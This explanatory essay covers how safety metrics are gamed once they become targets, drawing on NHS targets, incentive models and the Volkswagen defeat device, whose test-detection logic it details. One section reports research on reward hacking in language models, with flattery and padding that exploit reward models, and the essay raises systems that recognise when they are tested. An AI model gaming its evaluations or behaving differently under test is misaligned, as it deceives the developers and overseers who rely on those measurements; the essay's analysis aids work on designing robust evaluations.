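# How safety metrics are gamed once they become targets, and how to design ones that hold up

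## What gaming a safety metric means

A safety metric is a number that stands for a harm or risk, such as the pollutants in a car's exhaust or the injuries at a workplace. Regulators, companies and buyers rely on these numbers because they can seldom observe safety directly. Once a good number brings approval or money, the people responsible for it have a reason to improve it, and they can often do so without making anything much safer. Scholars of economics and public administration call this gaming.

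Diesel cars are a well-documented example. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. Two Volkswagen models had passed the official laboratory test, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxides that the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today, the university's news service.

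Measured safety is what the metric records, in this case the nitrogen oxides that came out of the exhaust in the laboratory. Real safety is the harm or risk that the metric should represent, in this case the pollution that people breathe. A metric becomes a target when an institution attaches rewards, penalties, approval or reputation to it. The laboratory test was a target because a model that failed it could not go on sale. Gaming means improving measured safety in ways that do not improve real safety as much, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. This definition includes mixed cases, which are common. For example, a hospital may shorten its queues and also report them as shorter than they are.

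### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Writers on the subject usually invoke one of three statements, often as if they were interchangeable. They make different claims.

The economist Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. His memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) describes the origin of the "law" named after him. Around 1970 the Bank's economists estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and found the relationship quite stable. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its controls on bank lending in 1971. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster than the estimated relationship implied, while the relationship for a narrower measure held. Goodhart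 saw much the same thing in other developed countries. Many of these relationships broke down between 1972 and 1974, but the worst failure almost always involved the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart summed this up by saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The claim is about a statistical relationship, which can collapse without anyone acting in bad faith. In the original example, the British banks wanted deposits and had no interest in how the Bank's statistics looked. Critics at the time instead attributed the surge in money to lax policy. The entry adds that authorities who set a target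 want to show that they have met it, so they may hold back when they see someone manipulating the result.

In the same decade, the American social psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it should be tracking. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote this claim in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and remark that it arguably has priority over Goodhart's. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Some departments under pressure to raise it made the number unreliable by leaving complaints off the record until they had solved them. Some also corrupted the administration of justice by striking deals that gave burglars caught in the act lighter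 sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

Most people now quote a shorter sentence: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities. Hood and Piotrowska note in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that Strathern was following an essay Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier. Her wording extends Goodhart's point from statistical regularities to measures of any kind, and it drops the hedges. Goodhart wrote that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, and Campbell that an indicator gets gradually worse as people rely on it more for decisions. Read literally, Strathern's sentence would mean that every exhaust test and injury rate is worthless once it becomes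 a target, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Campbell's version is the most useful of the three for safety. It describes the damage as a matter of degree, so a designer can hope to limit it, and it includes the possibility that a target makes people less safe than they would be without one.

### Four kinds of gaming

The English National Health Service in the early 2000s had examples of each kind of gaming. From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each NHS trust (the local bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services), which summarized its performance on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of trusts with poor ratings faced public shaming and a higher risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, gathered the evidence on how trusts responded.

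Misreporting means recording something other than what happened. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence at a third of the trusts that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

Test-specific behaviour means being safer during a test than in ordinary use. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring waits in emergency departments. The Volkswagen cars are another example.

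Favourable accounting means choosing the definition, baseline or method that gives the best number. One target required patients admitted as emergencies to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours, and some staff met it by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. Another target required patients to be seen within four hours, so other hospitals kept them waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting it.

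Displaced effort means improving the measured part of safety and neglecting the rest. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number is probably higher.

These kinds of gaming can overlap. Calling a trolley a bed is close to falsifying a record, and the queue of ambulances also displaced effort, since a crew waiting outside a hospital could not answer the next call. The distinctions are still useful because each kind calls for a different check. An auditor who compares records with what happened will catch a "corrected" ambulance time but would find nothing wrong at the eye clinic, where the reported waits for new patients could be accurate.

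Only some gaming is fraud. Hood and Piotrowska point out that "gaming" has no single accepted definition, and that everyday usage separates it from outright lying, much as people separate tax avoidance from tax evasion. They cite a 1950s Soviet cartoon in which a nail factory meets a production target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. The factory did make the nail, and no rule forbids it. They limit their own definition to conduct that is not clearly illegal. Here, the term also covers misreporting, because a falsified number and a merely flattering one leave the public with the same problem.

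Even false records are not always deliberate. In 2002 auditors made spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. An earlier investigation found nine trusts that had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments looked deliberate, but junior staff had made others by following an established but incorrect procedure. An institution that looks only for fraud will therefore miss much of the gap between measured and real safety and, judging by the eye clinic, may miss some of the worst harm.

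Much of the reported improvement in England may have been real. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, and the national auditors found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. By March 2003, English records showed almost nobody waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. But while official figures for 2004/05 showed 96% of emergency patients seen within four hours, only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Faulty memory or old record-keeping systems may explain some of the difference. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could say how far gaming had offset the gains, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

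Bevan and Hood also doubted that the amount of gaming would hold steady. The studies they reviewed found gaming in a minority of the organisations examined, between 7% and 33%. But when a manager who reports honestly gets a poor rating and a neighbour who games the target gets a good one, the honest manager has a reason to start gaming too. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good.

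### Poor proxies and noise

A safety metric can diverge from real safety even when nobody has gamed it. This happens for two common reasons, both easy to mistake for gaming.

Sometimes the metric was a poor proxy from the start, and honest reporting would not have fixed it. In the 1990s the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had very high death rates, which the hospital made no attempt to hide. Bevan and Hood observe that those deaths would not have lowered the hospital's star rating if star ratings had existed then, because the ratings did not count deaths of that kind. A later study of adult intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its care.

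*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes weak metrics from gamed ones, though the two problems tend to occur together. For example, students who sit at the front of a classroom usually get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the link between seat and grade will probably disappear, even though no student has tried to exploit it, because sitting there didn't cause the learning. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, they will game the metric by competing for the front row. The way to fix a weak metric is to tie it more closely to the causes of the outcome. To prevent gaming, Manheim suggests measures such as keeping the metric secret or varying it at random, which would not help if the metric was irrelevant to begin with.

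The other reason is chance. Serious accidents are rare in any one place, so the counts are small and can vary greatly in percentage terms from year to year. Suppose a factory averages four injuries a year at a constant underlying risk, and the injuries are independent. The yearly count then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the probability of two or fewer injuries is e⁻⁴(1 + 4 + 8), or about 24%. In roughly one year out of four, then, the factory can announce that it has at least halved its injuries from the average when nothing has changed. Real data look much like this. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 17 years of American records of the total recordable incident rate, which relates the number of reportable injuries to hours worked. They found that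 the injuries occurred almost entirely at random and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths. They concluded that using the rate to compare companies or teams is statistically invalid in nearly every practical case.

Chance also misleads institutions that pick winners by score. If each score is the sum of real safety and random error, the highest scorers will tend to be both safe and lucky, so their real safety will on average be lower than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic way a metric diverges from its goal, and one that affects every imperfect metric. A regulator who rewards the ten highest-scoring factories out of a hundred should expect most of them to score lower the following year, and should not take the decline as proof that they cheated.

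Noise can also give people a motive to game a metric. If about 2% of patients die, a surgeon who operates on 100 people a year expects two deaths, and one more raises the published rate by half. Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that surgeons with published death rates became reluctant to take high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from an operation.

The headline figure alone is not enough to distinguish a poor proxy, random error and gaming. A poor proxy is usually poor before anyone attaches a reward to it. Random error pushes the number in both directions and shrinks as the data accumulate. Gaming tends to appear after the reward is introduced and to move the number in the rewarded direction, and it often leaves a recognisable pattern in the records. Ambulance response times plotted minute by minute should tail off unevenly, but in the trusts that "corrected" them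 there is a spike at eight minutes, followed by a sudden drop. Neither chance nor a badly chosen metric would put a spike exactly at the target. Goodhart's evidence was somewhat similar. The oil shock and the inflation of the early 1970s could have upset any of the monetary relationships, but they do not explain why the one chosen as a target so often fared worst.

### The choices in designing a metric

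All of these troubles enter through decisions that somebody makes when setting up a metric. The main ones, in the order in which the following sections take them, are:

1. How will people respond once the number counts, and can the designer estimate that in advance?
2. Under what conditions does the test take place, and how closely do they resemble ordinary use?
3. Against what baseline does anyone claim an improvement?
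4. Which events count, and who decides whether one has occurred?
5. Where do the thresholds lie, and what happens to those on either side?
6. Who takes the measurement, and who pays them?
7. How can the items in a test stay fresh when developers, such as those who build AI models, will aim at them?
8. What can a tester do when the thing under test is able to recognise the test?

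## Estimating in advance how a metric will respond to pressure

A designer can predict some failures of a metric from statistics alone. Others depend on what the people who produce the number want, and on how hard it is for them to change it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four categories: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four categories of failure

A regressional failure happens when someone picks winners by an imperfect score and so picks partly for luck, as the regulator in the previous section did when rewarding the ten best factories. Its size is fairly easy to estimate. If real safety and random error both follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the spread of scores, the best estimate is that a factory scoring ten points above average is only five points safer than average.

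An extremal failure happens when pressure pushes the metric into a range where its usual relationship to the goal does not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. An engineer who used readings from ordinary storms to predict damage would then underestimate the damage from the worst ones. The cause may be a formula that only roughly fit ordinary cases, or the system itself may behave differently at the extreme. Either way, the warning sign is a target far outside the range in which anyone has checked the metric.

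In a causal failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the outcome. Suppose a fire service finds that homes with smoke alarms have far fewer fire deaths, partly because cautious people are more likely to buy alarms. If the service then fits an alarm in every home, deaths will probably fall, but by less than the comparison suggested, because an alarm does not make its owner more cautious. Nobody has cheated, and the service could have foreseen the shortfall by asking why homes with alarms had fewer deaths.

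Adversarial failures come from people who have their own goals and react to the metric. The best-known example is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. In the story, British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect it, which increased the number of live cobras as well as the count of dead ones.

Gaming belongs in this last category, although people often game a metric by causing one of the other failures. Predicting how much gaming will occur requires both statistics and a theory of how people divide their effort.

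### The multitask model

The standard theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In earlier economic models of incentives, a worker usually had one task, so a reward affected only how hard the worker tried. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, so a reward also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Their main illustration is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

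In the model, the worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the added burden. The result depends heavily on whether the tasks are substitutes, where work on one makes work on the other harder (for instance because both use the same hours), or complements, where work on one makes the other easier.

For a teacher with one measurable task (task 1) and one unmeasurable task (task 2), the best reward per unit of measured performance is

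α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If a unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-level thinking that is worth twice as much, the best reward is zero. The denominator lowers the reward further when the measure is noisy (σ₁²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). If the two tasks are complements, the ratio is negative and the case for a reward is stronger.

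Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful the work is, and careless work is worth nothing. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and does not mind how it is divided between speed and care. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes the builder put all of that work into speed. The best contract is therefore a flat fee with no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

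This proof makes two strong assumptions, that attention is perfectly interchangeable between the two tasks and that the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. A milder version of the result applies much more widely. The harder it is to measure the work that competes with a rewarded task, the weaker the reward should be. An employer can also give the tasks to different people. For example, factory workers paid by the piece may neglect their machines, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that giving maintenance to someone else can reduce or eliminate the problem.

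### A worked example

The same approach applies when people manipulate the measure outright. Holmstrom and Milgrom say in a note that the employer must then weigh the resources wasted on manipulation against the real work the reward brings. A small example with invented numbers shows how this balance can shift.

A factory's safety manager chooses an amount *a* of real safety work and an amount *g* of gaming. The metric cannot tell them apart and reads *a* + *g*. The manager's payoff is

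b(a + g) + wa − (c_a·a²/2 + c_g·g²/2 + k·a·g).

Here *b* is the reward per point on the metric, and *w* is the manager's own motive for making the factory safer. The costs of real work and of gaming are *c_a* and *c_g*, and *k* is the extent to which the two compete for effort. In this example, *c_a* = 4, *c_g* = 1, *k* = 1.5 and *w* = 4, so gaming has a much lower cost than real work. The table shows the manager's best choice at several values of *b*, with a higher *c_g* in the last row.

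| Reward per point (b) | Cost of gaming (c_g) | Real safety (a) | Gaming (g) | Measured safety (a + g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.4 | 1 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.14 | 2.29 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.07 | 0.47 | 2.55 |

Up to a reward of 2.4, the manager does more real safety work as the reward rises and does no gaming, so measured safety equals real safety. The first small amount of gaming has almost no cost of its own, because *c_g*·*g*²/2 is flat at *g* = 0, but it gets in the way of real work, which adds a cost of *k* × *a*, or 1.5*a*, per unit of gaming. A manager who is not yet gaming does real work up to the point where *b* + 4 = 4*a*, so *a* = (*b* + 4)/4. Gaming is therefore worthwhile once *b* is greater than 1.5(*b* + 4)/4, which happens when *b* passes 2.4.

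Beyond that point, each extra unit of reward adds 1.43 units of gaming and removes 0.29 units of real work. At a reward of 4.5, real safety is back to 1, its level with no reward, while the metric is at 4. Any higher reward leaves the factory less safe than if nobody had set a target, which is the possibility Campbell raised. But someone who saw only the metric would think the policy was working better than ever, because measured safety rises more than four times as fast once gaming begins.

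Now suppose the regulator makes gaming harder, so that *c_g* rises from 1 to 4 while the reward stays at 5. Real safety more than doubles, from 0.86 to 2.07, but measured safety falls from 4.57 to 2.55. An official who judged the change by the metric would reverse it. Measured results worsened in a similar way in China, where reported air pollution rose after the government automated its monitors.

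Raising *c_g* slows gaming but does not change the reward at which it starts, because the first bit still costs almost nothing in itself. A penalty that applies from the first unit would delay the start. If audits added an expected penalty of 1 for every unit of gaming, the manager would not begin until the reward reached 4, by which time real safety would be 2. A stronger motive of the manager's own would also delay gaming. With *w* at 8 instead of 4, it would start at 4.8, but if the bonus eroded that motive, gaming would start sooner than the table suggests.

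The example leaves out a lot. Its reward rises smoothly with each point, whereas many real rewards depend on meeting a threshold, like China's limits on accidental deaths, so the temptation to game the metric is strongest near that threshold. The example also assumes that the designer knows the costs, which designers in human organisations rarely do.

### A forecast for AI systems

AI developers have an advantage in making these estimates because they can often inspect the incentives directly. They commonly train a language model against a reward model, a program that scores its answers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses this access, together with the multitask model, to predict which qualities an AI system will neglect.

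For each quality of an answer, such as accuracy or brevity, Wang and Huang compare the weight *r* that the reward model gives it with its true value *v* to the developer. A developer can often calculate *r* from the reward model itself and estimate *v* by asking experts or users. They then calculate an index, *D* = λ(*r*/*v*) + (1 − λ), where λ is the degree to which the system's behaviour follows the evaluation and not the developer's real aims. If λ is 0.5, a quality that the reward model weights at twice its true value has an index of 1.5, one weighted at half its true value has 0.75, and one that it ignores has 0.5. The forecast is that the system will shift effort from qualities with a low index to those with a high one. Wang and Huang note that this fits two known habits of language models: flattery, which human raters may reward when they cannot tell a pleasing wrong answer from an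 unwelcome right one, and padding, which is rewarded when longer answers score better.

They expect the problem to get worse as AI systems use more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination as well as on their own. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a fixed share of those pairs matters, and spending on evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools, evaluation will cover a shrinking fraction of what can go wrong.

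The index seems more useful for spotting the most neglected qualities than for predicting exactly which ones will lose effort. Wang and Huang put the dividing line at 1 for qualities that are equally hard to produce. But their model fixes the system's total effort, so a quality with an index just above 1 can still lose effort to others with much higher indexes. This assumption also means that a reward can only redistribute effort, not increase the total. Their proof that distortion is inevitable compares the outcome with an ideal division of effort, so it does not show that a real developer would do better without the evaluation.

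### When a test should be predictable

Lazear (2006) used police patrols as a metaphor for exams in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. He showed that whether a secret test is harder to game than a published one depends on how hard it is for people to do the right thing. Designers often assume that the secret test is harder to game.

Suppose police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road where every mile is equally dangerous, and they fine a speeding driver $50 for each patrolled mile. If they keep their positions secret, each mile carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine, so speeding costs an expected $5 a mile. A driver who gains $4 a mile from speeding will obey the limit along the whole road, while one who gains $8 will speed all the way. If the police announce their positions, both drivers will slow down for the 10 patrolled miles and speed for the other 90. Secrecy therefore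 prevents much more speeding by the first driver, but announcing the positions prevents more by the second.

Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated where the right action is difficult. For students who find learning hard, that means announcing exactly what will be on the test, since the possibility of being tested on anything in the syllabus may not be enough to make them study. Students who learn easily do better with a less predictable test. In a mixed population, the better choice depends on how many people are of each kind. With the figures above, secrecy produces more compliance overall if more than a tenth of drivers are of the $4 kind.

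*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) applies similar reasoning to actual policing. It shows that the best strategy can include short, intense bursts of enforcement, and finds support for the theory in traffic data from the Belgian police.

By this argument, a safety inspector should publish the checklist when inspections are rare and fines are small compared with the cost of compliance, and keep it secret when the expected fine is high enough to make people comply with everything. The argument assumes that people weigh the odds of inspection, which they know, against the cost of complying, and that anyone who complies on a checked item has really complied. The second assumption is reasonable for a driver passing a patrol car, but a factory may be able to falsify its records, and would know from a published checklist which ones to falsify. If some miles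 of road are more dangerous than others, announcing patrols on the worst ones becomes more attractive.

### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

Another option is to keep the metric but let less depend on it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much less for decisions such as what interest rate a bank charges or which students a college admits. The same mathematics would apply to a regulator who uses each factory's safety score to decide how closely to supervise it.

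Each factory has a natural score η, which it would get if nothing depended on the result, and a gaming ability γ. The regulator gives the score a weight β when making decisions. Factories respond by inflating their scores in proportion to that weight, so the regulator sees *x* = η + *m*βγ, where *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate in general. A higher β makes better use of the information in the scores but also makes the scores less informative.

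In their numerical example, natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and *m* is 1. A naive regulator, who studied the scores before they mattered, would use a weight of 1. A regulator who noticed the gaming and kept re-estimating the relationship until the answer stopped changing would settle at about 0.68. The best weight is lower still, at about 0.59. Because 0.68 is already the best fit to the data it produces, a slightly lower weight barely reduces accuracy, while it reduces gaming and improves the data straight away. The best fit to the improved data would then be a weight of 0.74, but the regulator has to keep the weight at 0.59, because the factories would respond to a higher one by gaming more.

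Nearly all of the gain in this example comes from taking gaming into account at all, and only a little from the extra restraint. With the rest of the rule adjusted to suit each weight, the formula in Frankel and Kartik gives the naive regulator an average squared error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the scores. Taking gaming into account lowers the error to 0.32, at a weight of 0.68, and the extra restraint lowers it to 0.29, at a weight of 0.59. The extra restraint can help much more when the least safe factories are also the best at gaming, which is plausible because a company that cuts corners on safety may also be more willing to game its numbers.

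The result rests on several assumptions:

- The decision is a straight-line function of the score.
- Factories differ in gaming ability. If they all inflated their scores by the same amount, the regulator could simply subtract it.
- The regulator can commit to the lower weight. A single regulator might manage this, but a bank that ignored useful information would lose business to its competitors.
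- Gaming is pure waste, and the regulator wants only to judge each factory accurately.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for safety. Regulators usually want a metric to make factories safer as well as to sort them, and Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their result could reverse if the designer wants to encourage higher performance. In the worked example, cutting the reward from 5 to 2.4 raises real safety, but cutting it further, to zero, lowers safety again. Their advice for metrics with several parts is easier to follow. They recommend reducing the weight most on the parts that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score might rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using this month.

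### Does every measure fail?

These calculations would have little point unless some measures stayed good after becoming targets. Strathern wrote that none do, but Dan Davies (2026) argues in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that her sentence "can't be right". Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have been against targets in general. Davies also gives the example of a vaccination programme that aims to reduce smallpox, where the number of cases is still a good measure of smallpox after it becomes the target. His earlier post, *goodhart as epistemologist*, makes the same point about a thermostat, which both measures and targets the temperature of a room.

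Davies thinks Goodhart's original wording was better because it referred to statistical regularities. He reads the law as applying to proxies, which stand in for something the manager cannot observe, but not to the outputs the manager wants or the inputs the manager pays for. He would therefore set a desired output and a budget, and let the people doing the work decide how to produce that output. He sees "teaching to the test" as a failure to test the right thing.

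Readers of the post objected that nobody can count smallpox cases directly. A health service can count only the cases that it detects or that someone reports, so it could lower the number by testing less or by scaring doctors out of reporting. Davies accepts that an output may be measured inaccurately but treats that as a separate problem from Goodhart's law. For a safety metric, this distinction matters little, because a false injury count does the same damage either way. One reader noted that central banks answer for inflation but that it would be risky to let them compile the inflation figures too. On this view, an output measure is protected when the people judged by it cannot easily change the count without changing the output itself.

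Davies is right that the general claim fails. The worked example is a counterexample, because the metric is a target at every reward above zero but stays perfectly accurate up to a reward of 2.4. The regressional effect applies to every imperfect metric, but it only means that high scores tend to overstate safety. A factory with a high score is still likely to be safer than one with a low score. However, his exemption for outputs is too broad for safety metrics, since the outputs are often events that somebody has to report.

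He also concedes that few managers can rely on "a completely trustworthy subsystem". For the rest, he endorses using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and having them trigger a closer investigation instead of an automatic reward or punishment. In the worked example, this lowers *b* and makes gaming harder.

### Questions for the designer

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a proposed metric, which means imagining how people could game it before they have the chance. Three questions based on the models can help with this.

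An estimate of how a metric will respond to pressure should list everyone who can alter the data or decide what goes into it. Manheim includes the people who administer the system as well as the people it measures.

The designer should compare how hard it is to gain a point by gaming with how hard it is to gain one by real improvement, and find out how much both vary between organisations. The designer should also check whether gaming takes time away from safety work and whether the first small falsification carries any penalty. Designers can sometimes estimate these factors. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Bjorkegren and colleagues, who developed a method for setting decision rules that people will try to manipulate and demonstrated its value in a field experiment.

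The designer needs to know what rewards depend on the metric, including money, jobs, reputations and permission to operate, and how much safety work people would do without them. A strong reward can displace this unrewarded work.

The English ambulance target would have done badly on all three. Ambulance trusts recorded their own response times, changing a recorded nine minutes to eight took far less effort than reaching a patient a minute sooner, and a manager's job could depend on the result.

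## Choosing test conditions: diesel emissions and the Volkswagen case

A car's emissions depend on its speed, the slope of the road, the temperature of the engine and how hard the driver accelerates. A regulator who wants to compare cars fairly has to fix these conditions and publish them so that other laboratories can repeat the test. Manufacturers therefore know exactly which conditions their cars' emissions will be measured under.

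### The official test

The official test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a machine with rollers that let a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a set pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American pattern, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h.

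Before selling a new model in the United States, a manufacturer had to send its test results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and obtain a certificate. It also had to list and justify every feature that adjusted the emissions controls in response to conditions such as temperature, speed or gear. The EPA would refuse the certificate if one of these features was a defeat device, which American law defines as a feature that makes the controls less effective in conditions drivers can normally expect. The law makes exceptions if the test itself covers those conditions, or if the car needs the feature to start the engine or to prevent damage or an accident.

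A single fixed test condition can be enough to make a car's test results differ from its emissions on the road. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Laboratories ran the official test with the air conditioning off, so the extra pollution did not appear in the results. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

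### How the software recognised the test

Volkswagen's method was much more elaborate. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked it out from the software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The software ran on the engine control unit, a small computer that reads the car's sensors and sets the fuel injection and emissions controls. Bosch made the unit and wrote its code, and each carmaker adapted the code to its own models by setting the constants. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch also created the defeat device and that Volkswagen then enabled it.

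The device depended on a signal with the innocent name of "acoustic condition". When the signal was 1, the engine ran on the settings that passed the test, and when it was 0, the engine ran on the settings for the road. The program set the signal in four steps:

1. When the engine started, it checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted temperatures ran from −50 to 140 °C, so nearly every trip began with the signal at 1.
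2. As the car moved, it kept track of the time and the distance travelled.
3. It compared the two with pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distances that a car could plausibly have covered by that moment in one of the official tests.
4. Once the car strayed outside a pair of curves, the program ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. When it had ruled out every test, it changed the signal to 0.

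For example, a car that had covered eight kilometres in five minutes would be far ahead of the FTP-75 schedule. The program first included the curves in 2007, when it checked five pairs. By 2009 it checked seven, and later versions checked ten pairs, which covered test patterns from several parts of the world.

The program kept the car on its test settings until there was evidence that no test was under way, because switching settings during a test could make the car fail it. Staying on the test settings during a road trip would only make the car run cleanly for longer than Volkswagen intended.

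Contag and colleagues then wrote a tool that searches engine software for curves matching known tests. They collected 963 versions of Volkswagen Group software, partly from the company's own website for repair shops and partly from enthusiasts' sites. The tool successfully analysed 924 of them and found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44%. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of those versions, while the other 73 had curves set so that no trip could match them. The versions were not a random sample and many cars can run the same version, so 44% is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagens with a defeat device.

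They also looked for evidence that the signal changed emissions. In at least 268 of the 406 versions, the signal could affect exhaust gas recirculation, which lowers nitrogen oxides by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine. In 247 of those, it determined which settings the engine used. Some software from 2016, after Volkswagen had admitted to cheating, still contained matching curves, although their presence does not prove that they still had any effect.

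### Why Volkswagen used it

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and accepted as true the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. According to this statement, selling diesel cars in the United States was an important strategic goal for Volkswagen, but the country was introducing much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which would apply in full to 2007 models. In 2006 the supervisors of the new engine realised that they could not design one that met the limits and still attracted enough customers.

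Every way of reducing nitrogen oxides had a drawback that drivers would notice. Contag and colleagues explain that recirculating more exhaust produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that under normal load Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles, when the rules required 120,000. A storage catalyst traps nitrogen oxides but fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine has to burn extra fuel for several seconds to clear it. Larger engines instead used a urea solution, carried in a tank. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used less of the solution on the road than in the test. This let it fit a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and let drivers go longer between services.

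In the terms of the previous section's model, gaming was much easier than real improvement. Audi had already developed software that could recognise a test, and Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea.

Some engineers objected from the beginning. In May 2006 one of them wrote in an email that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating and that Volkswagen could "absolutely not" use it in that form in the American engine. Others took their concerns to the head of engine development that autumn. At a meeting in November he decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. After another dispute in October 2007, a supervisor again approved the project.

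In about 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars on the test settings for too long. Volkswagen had not built the exhaust system to withstand this, so an error that had seemed harmless turned out to be expensive. The engineers changed the software so that cars started each trip on the road settings and switched to the test settings only when the program recognised a test.

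Volkswagen also added a check on the steering wheel, because nobody turns it while a car is on rollers. Contag and colleagues found this check in four versions of the software from December 2014. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, the software ruled out a test. This check allowed the curves to be much looser, and one pair matched ten official tests. A senior supervisor had approved the check in April 2013. Volkswagen installed it in cars already on the road during routine maintenance, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

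### How road tests exposed the gap

The first public evidence came from a small project. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), Horiba, which makes measuring instruments, contacted the West Virginia University team in November 2012 about a request from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000.

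For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues checked three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, for faults and fitted them with portable measuring equipment. They then drove the cars over five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, separately put the two Volkswagens through the official test in its own laboratory.

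| Car | Main control for nitrogen oxides | Official laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, car A | Storage catalyst | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen, car B | Urea solution | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
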